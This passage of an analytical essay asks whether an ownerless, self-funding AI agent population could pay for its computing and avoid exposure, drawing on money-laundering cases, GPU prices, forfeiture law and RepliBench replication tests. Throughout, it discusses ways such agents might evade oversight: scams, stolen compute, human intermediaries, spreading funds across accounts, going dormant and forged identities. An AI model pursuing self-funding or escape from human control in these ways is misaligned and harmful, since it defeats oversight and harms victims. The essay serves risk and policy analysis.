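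Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor, according to the blog Rentier Digital. A personal blog is a weak source, but the claim is plausible because the IRS requires applicants for a tax number to name a responsible individual, and the bank should have asked for a human controller.

BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) argues that the case exposes a gap in the Corporate Transparency Act. If Manfred controls the company, there is no human to report, and if a human controls it, Manfred is not really the founder. But more than a year earlier, the Treasury had exempted American companies from reporting, so the company did not have to report either way.

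The Rogue AI Agent Tracker (2026), an anonymous website, scores agents on ten abilities that could help them escape human control. In June 2026 it gave them four out of ten for funding themselves, the lowest of the ten scores. The scores are one observer's opinion, but the low score for funding is consistent with the earnings in the table.

The tracker also lists an attack on 14 wallets at Bankr, a service that lets AI agents trade cryptocurrency. Bankr responded by disabling transfers. The company that runs such a service can therefore stop an agent from spending the money in its wallet.

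According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, agents are not legal persons anywhere, and the law attributes their acts to their owners. That rule can be applied to all four agents in the table. But their creators wanted publicity, and an agent with no owner might avoid it, so these cases are poor evidence about whether ownerless agents exist.

### Showing who an agent works for

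Payment companies have begun building ways for agents to identify themselves. In 2025 Mastercard introduced a system in which registered agents pay with digital tokens linked to a cardholder. Visa proposed that approved agents add a cryptographic signature to their requests, so that shops can tell them from other bots. In Google's scheme, the customer signs a digital record of what the agent may buy, which the bank and the shop can check later. NIST, the American standards agency, began work on agent identity in 2026.

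These schemes are mostly meant to help a shop confirm that a real customer authorised a purchase, and they rely on a bank that has already identified the customer. An agent with no owner would fail the check because it would not be acting for any customer. But the schemes are voluntary. In 2025, the exchange Coinbase also launched a way for software to pay websites directly in stablecoins without opening an account. If enough sellers accept payments like these, an unidentified agent would not need a card.

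Delaware's draft is stricter because it would require AI companies to tell everyone they deal with that they are part of a test. This disclosure would help people who deal with agents that follow the law.

Greytak and Burkhart would make the businesses that handle the money responsible. They want AML duties to apply to anyone who can control a cryptocurrency service or profits from it, even if the service is described as decentralised. They aim to stop people from designing services for which nobody is accountable.

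### Confiscation without a defendant

American prosecutors can sue property instead of a person, a procedure called civil forfeiture. The case over the Prince Group coins, for example, is called *United States v. Approximately 127,271 Bitcoin*. The government files a complaint explaining how the property is connected to a crime, notifies anyone who appears to have an interest in the property, and usually publishes a notice on an official website for 30 days. People who were not notified directly generally have 60 days from the start of publication to file a claim.

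If somebody files a valid claim, the government has to prove that the property was more likely than not connected with crime. If nobody files one, the government can ask for a default judgment, and no one challenges its evidence. For most property worth up to $500,000, a federal agency can complete an uncontested forfeiture without going to court.

European law is less suited to confiscating ownerless money. The EU's 2024 confiscation directive requires member states to allow confiscation without a conviction when, for example, a suspect has died or fled, but that rule applies only if there was a suspect. The directive also covers unexplained wealth, but only if a court is satisfied that the wealth comes from organised crime.

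None of these procedures applies to money that an AI agent earned lawfully. The closest rules cover unclaimed property. American states take over bank accounts whose owners have been out of contact, typically for three to five years, and keep the money in case the owner returns. In Britain, a dissolved company's remaining property normally passes to the Crown. An account from which an AI agent makes payments every day would not look abandoned, so a state might never take it over. No court has decided whether activity by software counts as contact from an owner.

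Bayern imagines a robot's LLC buying a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company and go to court. If the judge dissolves the company, it is unclear who should get the house, because the seller has already received a fair price and the state has no obvious claim. Bayern concludes that courts would have little reason to intervene.

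A law written with owners in mind can fail to reach something that has no owner. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixing service. Greytak and Burkhart describe how an appeals court ruled in 2024 that some of the service's programs were not "property" under the sanctions law, because nobody could alter them or exclude others from using them. A court would almost certainly treat an AI agent's coins as property, though, because whoever has the secret key controls them.

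### Is ownerless money easier to take?

Once the authorities have found criminal money and can reach it, they should be able to confiscate it more easily if it has no owner. Software cannot file a claim in its own name, so the government would probably win by default. Confiscation usually takes years in Europe, but an uncontested American case can end within months.

This advantage shrinks if the software controls a company. A company is a legal person, so unlike software that holds coins directly, it can contest the case, even if it has no members. Bayern thinks an autonomous company would need to be able to hire a lawyer, or have one on retainer from the start, to avoid losing lawsuits by default. But an LLC is easier to find than software that holds coins directly, because it has a public registration and an address for legal documents.

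The main counterargument is that nobody can threaten software with prison. Human suspects often give up passwords, money or accomplices in exchange for a shorter sentence. After the search of James Zhong's house, for example, he voluntarily surrendered about 1,000 more bitcoins.

But that was only about 2 per cent of what the police had already found. In the Bitfinex case too, most of the money came from a search before any arrest. The police can also search for an AI agent's keys on the servers where it runs. If the agent has copies on many machines, the police have more places to find the keys, but any copy they miss could move the coins first.

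The threat of prison would still work on people who help the software. Someone may have signed as a guarantor, posed as an owner or rented out a server knowing what it was for. These helpers could lead the police to accounts and machines, but they might not know the keys or how many copies of the software exist.

The form of the money probably matters more than the missing owner. The authorities can take bank balances and some stablecoins without a confession or a private key, so the lack of an owner mostly helps the authorities with those assets. A court can also award them all of the bitcoin by default judgment, but they can't move it without the private keys.

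## Would an AI population's need for money expose it?

A small AI population could probably cover its costs for years without anyone realising that it had no owner. A large one would be easier to notice, because it would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year with companies that usually know their biggest customers. But those companies might still not realise that no human was behind the account. Nobody has observed such a population, so the argument rests on evidence about criminals, tests of AI agents and a fair amount of conjecture.

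### What the money would buy

The main expense would almost certainly be computing. AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that cloud companies rent out by the hour. On 28 November 2026 an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Other measures are fairly close. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $2.82, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) adds that the median advertised price in October was $3.53. A year has 8,760 hours, so one H100 costs:

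$2.95 × 8,760 = $25,842 a year

The table scales up this hourly cost and compares the totals with sums from the cryptocurrency cases. It also shows totals at a round $2 an hour, because long contracts can be cheaper.

| | 100 GPUs | 10,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent at $2 an hour | $1.75 million | $175 million | $1.75 billion |
| Yearly rent at $2.95 an hour | $2.6 million | $258 million | $2.6 billion |
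| Rent at $2.95 as a share of illicit cryptocurrency in 2025 ($154 billion) | 0.002% | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| Rent at $2.95 compared with yearly freezes by Tether and Circle ($1.13 billion) | 0.2% | 23% | 2.3 times as much |
| Years of rent that the unfrozen Binance money would cover ($3.5 billion) | 1,350 | 13.5 | 1.35 |

Renting 100 GPUs for a year would cost the population about as much as a small company's payroll. Renting 10,000 would cost more than the three laundering networks at TD Bank moved in a typical year. Renting 100,000 would cost more than EU courts confiscated each year from 2010 to 2014, by Europol's estimate.

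Newer chips cost more per hour but also do more work. Their prices are too uncertain to be much use here. SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at $3.68 an hour for April 2026, and EconoTimes put it at $9.52 in November.

A hundred GPUs could run many copies. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that producing a million tokens (word fragments) with a freely downloadable model on rented hardware costs between $0.12 and $0.35. A copy writing 50 tokens a second nonstop would produce about 1.6 billion a year, at a cost of roughly $190 to $550. On those figures, the rent for 100 GPUs would keep about 5,000 to 14,000 copies writing. The real number of copies would be lower, since Ornn assumes that the GPUs are never idle and an agent also has to read. Even so, a population of hundreds of copies might need less money than many corner shops take in.

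### Could it earn that much?

Researchers treated money as part of the problem from early on. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) listed making money first among the abilities an AI system would need to replicate and adapt by itself, and pointed out that copies could spend their earnings on more copies, faster computing or even training better successors.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since built RepliBench, a set of tests for these abilities. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and renting computers from a cloud provider. When the institute introduced RepliBench in April 2025, the best models could rent the computers but struggled with the identity checks.

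The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent. The leading models did best at simplified tasks that involved obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

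The institute thought models were still unlikely to manage all this in the real world, where they would have to complete several steps in a row unnoticed. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four steps, and one attempt at each, would complete all four 13 per cent of the time. An agent can often try again, but a failed identity check may prompt a suspicious transaction report. The 60 per cent is also a combined score, so it doesn't show how often a model would get past a real bank. The institute found no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted. These results are more than a year old, and the newest models would probably score higher.

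Evidence of actual earnings is thinner. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as animation and architecture. The best agent in late 2025 finished 2.5 per cent of them to a professional standard, though that number is probably well out of date too. Qu and colleagues also mention a single claim, from a developer's LinkedIn post, that an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They put the cost of running one cheap model at about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week, which would leave such an agent with $32. An income of $200 a week would cover only 40 per cent of the rent on one H100.

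An AI population that rented GPUs to sell plain AI output would also make less profit than before. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose during 2026 while cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed down the price of AI output. Selling finished work, such as a piece of software, might pay better, but the customer could hire an ordinary AI agent for the same job.

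Qu and colleagues accept that self-sufficiency is difficult for now, but argue that an agent doesn't have to be good at everything or profitable all the time. It could survive on one narrow kind of work or on occasional good periods, and falling costs would give it more options. This seems right for a small population but less convincing for one that needs $258 million a year, because it would have to succeed in large markets against companies with the same models.

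Crime might pay an AI population better than honest work. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded that rogue agents could earn significant sums from existing kinds of scam, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent built for honest work could drift into crime because the returns are higher, although good safety training would make this less likely. But crime has victims, and their complaints give investigators the best chance of freezing the money.

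A population might also steal computing instead of paying for it. The *Rogue AI Agent Tracker* lists an experiment in which researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere released an AI-driven worm on a closed test network of 33 machines. The worm copied itself between machines and used the GPUs it had taken over to do its own reasoning. Stolen computing leaves no payment for a bank to notice, so the need for money would not expose a population that lived this way. The owner of the GPUs might notice the theft, though, because somebody usually wants to use a chip that costs $26,000 a year to rent.

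### Spending it or saving it

Suppose a population rented 10,000 H100s and spent everything it earned apart from a reserve of one month's rent, about $21.5 million. If the authorities froze 45 per cent of the reserve, as in the Binance case, the population would lose less than $10 million. That is little compared with the $258 million it spends in a year, but it is almost two weeks' rent, and a cloud company can switch off a customer who stops paying.

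If the same population had saved five years' rent, about $1.3 billion, it would be a far more attractive target for the authorities, but a single seizure would be less likely to end it. A 45 per cent freeze would cost it around $580 million and leave enough to pay rent for almost three more years.

It may not be possible to avoid saving altogether. GPU contracts of three months or longer typically require about a quarter of the price in advance, according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. For 10,000 GPUs, the advance payment would be:

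$2.35 × 8,760 × 10,000 × 0.25 = $51 million

For 100 GPUs it would be about half a million dollars. A population could avoid this by renting by the hour, but in early 2026 SemiAnalysis found that hourly capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. Anyone who wanted to grow at that time needed savings, a long contract or both, and a long contract for thousands of GPUs usually involves negotiating with a salesperson.

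### Getting the money to a supplier

The best reason to expect exposure is that the population can't use its income until a supplier accepts it. Large cloud companies normally take payment by card or bank transfer, which can be traced to a customer whom a bank should have identified. Qu and colleagues agree that agents would have trouble with banks because they have no legal identity, but expect them to use cryptocurrency, which some sellers of computing and AI models already accept.

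That works better for small amounts than for large ones. The advertised GPU prices that EconoTimes collected in October came from 34 providers. If a population divided its GPUs equally among that many, this is what each provider would see:

| Size of population | GPUs at each provider | Yearly payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GPUs | 3 | $76,000 |
| 10,000 GPUs | 294 | $7.6 million |
| 100,000 GPUs | 2,941 | $76 million |

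A customer who spends $76,000 is unremarkable, but one who spends $76 million is probably among a smaller provider's most important customers, and the provider's managers would expect to know something about the customer's business. More than 34 providers exist worldwide, but many have few GPUs to rent.

Suppliers can also act on much less evidence than courts need. A government has to connect money with a crime to confiscate it, but a cloud company can usually close an account because the customer broke its terms or gave a false name. Qu and colleagues suggest looking for unusual patterns of automated computing purchases, which would make suppliers part of the monitoring system, as banks already are.

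Relying on this is risky. Danske Bank kept serving profitable customers it had good reason to doubt, and a cloud company might do the same. The temptation was probably weaker in early 2026, when providers had sold all their capacity and could easily replace a customer they didn't trust. It would be stronger if they had unsold capacity.

Human intermediaries weaken the argument more. If a person or an ordinary company rents the machines, the supplier will be checking a real customer with real documents. The shell-company experiments suggest that a company need not be hard to obtain, as about a quarter of the providers who replied asked for no identification. AI agents can already find people to work for them. The *Rogue AI Agent Tracker* lists an agent that hired the staff of a real café, although a company had set that agent up.

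But if intermediaries kept 10 per cent of the money they handled, which is within the usual range of fees for laundering drug money, a population with a rent of $258 million would have to earn $287 million. Each intermediary would also know something about the operation, and could talk to the police, make a mistake or keep the money. And if the person who rents the machines can turn them off, the population is no longer fully independent of humans, even if the AIs are meant to be giving the orders.

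### Records, freezes and identical copies

A blockchain's public record is permanent, so the population would have to make payments that nobody could trace to it, either now or with the better tools of 2040. The Bitfinex and Silk Road cases show how long this risk can last.

But the record helps only if investigators have somewhere to start. In the cryptocurrency cases, they usually started from a theft or a known criminal market. A population with honest income would have no victim, and its payments would look like anyone else's. Investigators might start from the suppliers instead, because tracing firms can label the addresses where a cloud company receives payments and then look at who is paying, but they would find mostly ordinary customers.

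Stablecoins have the same limitation. An issuer can freeze tokens without knowing who holds them, but someone has to tell it which addresses to block. If the tokens came from lawful work, it's unclear who would ask for a freeze. Qu and colleagues propose laws that allow a self-funding agent's assets to be frozen or seized when it causes harm. That would give the authorities a reason to act even when the income is lawful, but only once they had noticed the agent.

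Spreading the money over many accounts would make each one less conspicuous. But copies of the same AI system tend to behave alike, so they may word their messages the same way, pay at the same times or make the same mistakes. Those similarities could link the accounts, a problem that few criminals have.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a population has 1,000 accounts and investigators have a one in a thousand chance of identifying each of them in a year. They then have a 63 per cent chance of identifying at least one. If the accounts have nothing in common, the population would lose an average of one account a year, which would do little harm. If investigators could use one account to recognise the rest, the population would probably lose them all within a year. Which outcome is more likely depends on how similar the copies are.

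However, the copies might not be distinctive. Millions of people use the same few AI models, so many lawful agents would behave similarly. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 finance-related tools that connect AI agents to outside services, and found that new ones increasingly let agents move money and trade instead of only reading data. As agents that do this become common, signs that an AI is operating an account will become weaker evidence.

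Suppose lawful agents operated 10 million accounts and the population operated 1,000. A test that caught 99 per cent of the population's accounts and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the others would catch 990 accounts and raise 10,000 false alarms. Investigators would need better evidence that the accounts were connected, such as a shared wallet or supplier. The population might also gradually become less uniform if its copies revised their own methods, as at Qu and colleagues' fourth level.

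### What the low confiscation figures mean here

Courts confiscate little criminal money, so they would probably confiscate little of an AI population's money too. The low confiscation rate is weak evidence that the population would go unnoticed, because the share of criminal money that somebody notices could be anywhere from about 4 to 67 per cent.

A report that nobody reads is harmless to a drug dealer, and to an AI population as long as the bank takes no action itself. But a bank that suspects a customer is software with no human behind it doesn't need to wait for the police, because it isn't supposed to have such a customer. If it closes the account, the population loses access to that bank even if the case never reaches court.

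Lawful income would remove the most common reason for an investigation, but banks also look for unusual activity. A company that pays large computing bills but has no staff, offices or salaries might look odd. Many ordinary AI start-ups would look much the same, so the bank could easily accept an innocent explanation. The population could still break the law even if it earned all its money from lawful work such as writing software, because in most countries it is a crime to give a bank a false owner's name or to leave taxes unpaid.

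### Where the comparison with criminals breaks down

An AI population would not leave some of the evidence that exposes human criminals. Jho Low bought a yacht and Qian Zhimin's assistant tried to buy houses, but software has no use for yachts or houses. It also has no former partner with a grudge or rival who tips off the police. Insiders supplied the decisive evidence in the Danske and 1MDB cases, and a population made up only of AI copies might have no insiders in the usual sense.

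An AI population would still need to buy computing for as long as it ran, and it would have far fewer sellers to choose from than a criminal with money to spend. A rich criminal can buy property, gold or a restaurant in almost any country, or can hide cash behind a wall and live on a salary for a few years.

An inactive copy, however, is only a file and costs very little to store. A population that attracted attention could in principle shut down nearly all its machines and start again later, while a human in hiding would still have to pay for food. How well this would work is conjecture. Somebody or something would have to restart the copies, and any that depend on a company's own model can run only if that company lets them.

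AI systems also lack things that criminals routinely use, such as a genuine passport, a face that matches it and relatives who will hold property for them. Forged documents and artificial video can partly replace these. FinCEN warned banks in November 2024 that fraudsters were using AI-generated images to get around identity checks. But a forged identity also has to pass later checks, and a customer who can never visit a branch is at a disadvantage when a bank becomes suspicious.

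An AI population's largest handicap may be its lack of trusted associates. Criminals choose partners they have known for years, and some enforce agreements with violence. Software that hired a stranger to hold its money could do neither, and would have trouble suing if the stranger stole it. Copies of an AI might trust one another more than criminals do, if they share the same goals. That would help with work they can do among themselves, but not with tasks that need a legal person.

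If investigators captured a copy of an AI, they could run it many times in a controlled setting and see how it responds to different questions, which they can't do with a human suspect. They couldn't offer it a shorter sentence in return for information, though, and nobody knows how much they would learn from the tests.

### AI in the hands of banks and investigators

The historical detection rates come mostly from a time when banks used simple rules and people read the results, but AI is changing that. Google Cloud said in 2023 that the monitoring software it sells to banks had helped HSBC confirm two to four times as many suspicious cases while cutting alerts by more than 60 per cent. If both figures are right, the share of alerts that led to a confirmed case rose at least fivefold. However, Google Cloud was describing its own product, and its figures don't show how many cases HSBC still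 misses.

Project Hertha, a 2025 test by the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England, used artificial payments, which made it possible to count the criminal accounts that went undetected. It examined whether the operator of a payment system, who sees payments between all the banks, could help each bank find such accounts. With the operator's analysis, the banks found 12 per cent more illicit accounts than without it. For kinds of crime that were new to the models, the improvement was 26 per cent. An AI population would probably behave in new ways, so the second result is more relevant, though the gain is moderate and comes from artificial data.

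AI could make a larger difference after banks file their reports, where investigators leave so many unread. In the imaginary country A, investigators had time to trace only half the money that banks reported. If AI let them trace all of it and nothing else changed, the confiscated share would rise from 1 to 2 per cent:

0.40 × 1.00 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.02

Courts would still confiscate very little. But investigators would have examined 40 per cent of all criminal money instead of 20 per cent, so exposure would increase much more than the confiscation figures suggest.

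The population could use similar AI tools to check how much its own payments stood out, and it might adapt faster than a bank can change its rules. Banks and police have some lasting advantages, such as private customer records and the legal power to demand more. They can also search old data again whenever their tools improve, and the population can't change payments it has already made.

### Could such a population grow rich unseen?

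Researchers who have considered ownerless AI populations mostly doubt that the authorities could stop all of them. According to PulseAugur, METR thought that shutting down hidden groups of rogue agents would probably be impractical. It nevertheless gave testing for this threat lower priority than testing models' general ability to act and adapt by themselves. Qu and colleagues argue that controls by cloud companies, platforms and governments would affect how common self-funding agents are, but not whether any exist, and that even a few could matter.

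Neither argument shows that such a population could become large and rich without anyone noticing. It is more plausible that a few small groups would survive than that one would reach 100,000 GPUs, because a group that large would need major contracts, while a small group's payments would go unnoticed.

The risk of exposure depends heavily on how quickly the population grows. Suppose it starts with 100 GPUs and doubles in size every year. It would take 6.6 years to reach 10,000 GPUs and another 3.3 to reach 100,000. If the yearly risk of exposure were 2 per cent up to 10,000 GPUs and 20 per cent above that, the population would have a 42 per cent chance of reaching 100,000 unexposed. If it doubled every three months instead, it would get there in two and a half years, and the same yearly risks would give it an 80 per cent chance.

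These risks are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the attention that rapid growth would attract. A population with 50,000 GPUs would have to get another 50,000 in three months to double in that time. If the market were as tight as it was in early 2026, it would be bidding against the largest AI companies for them.
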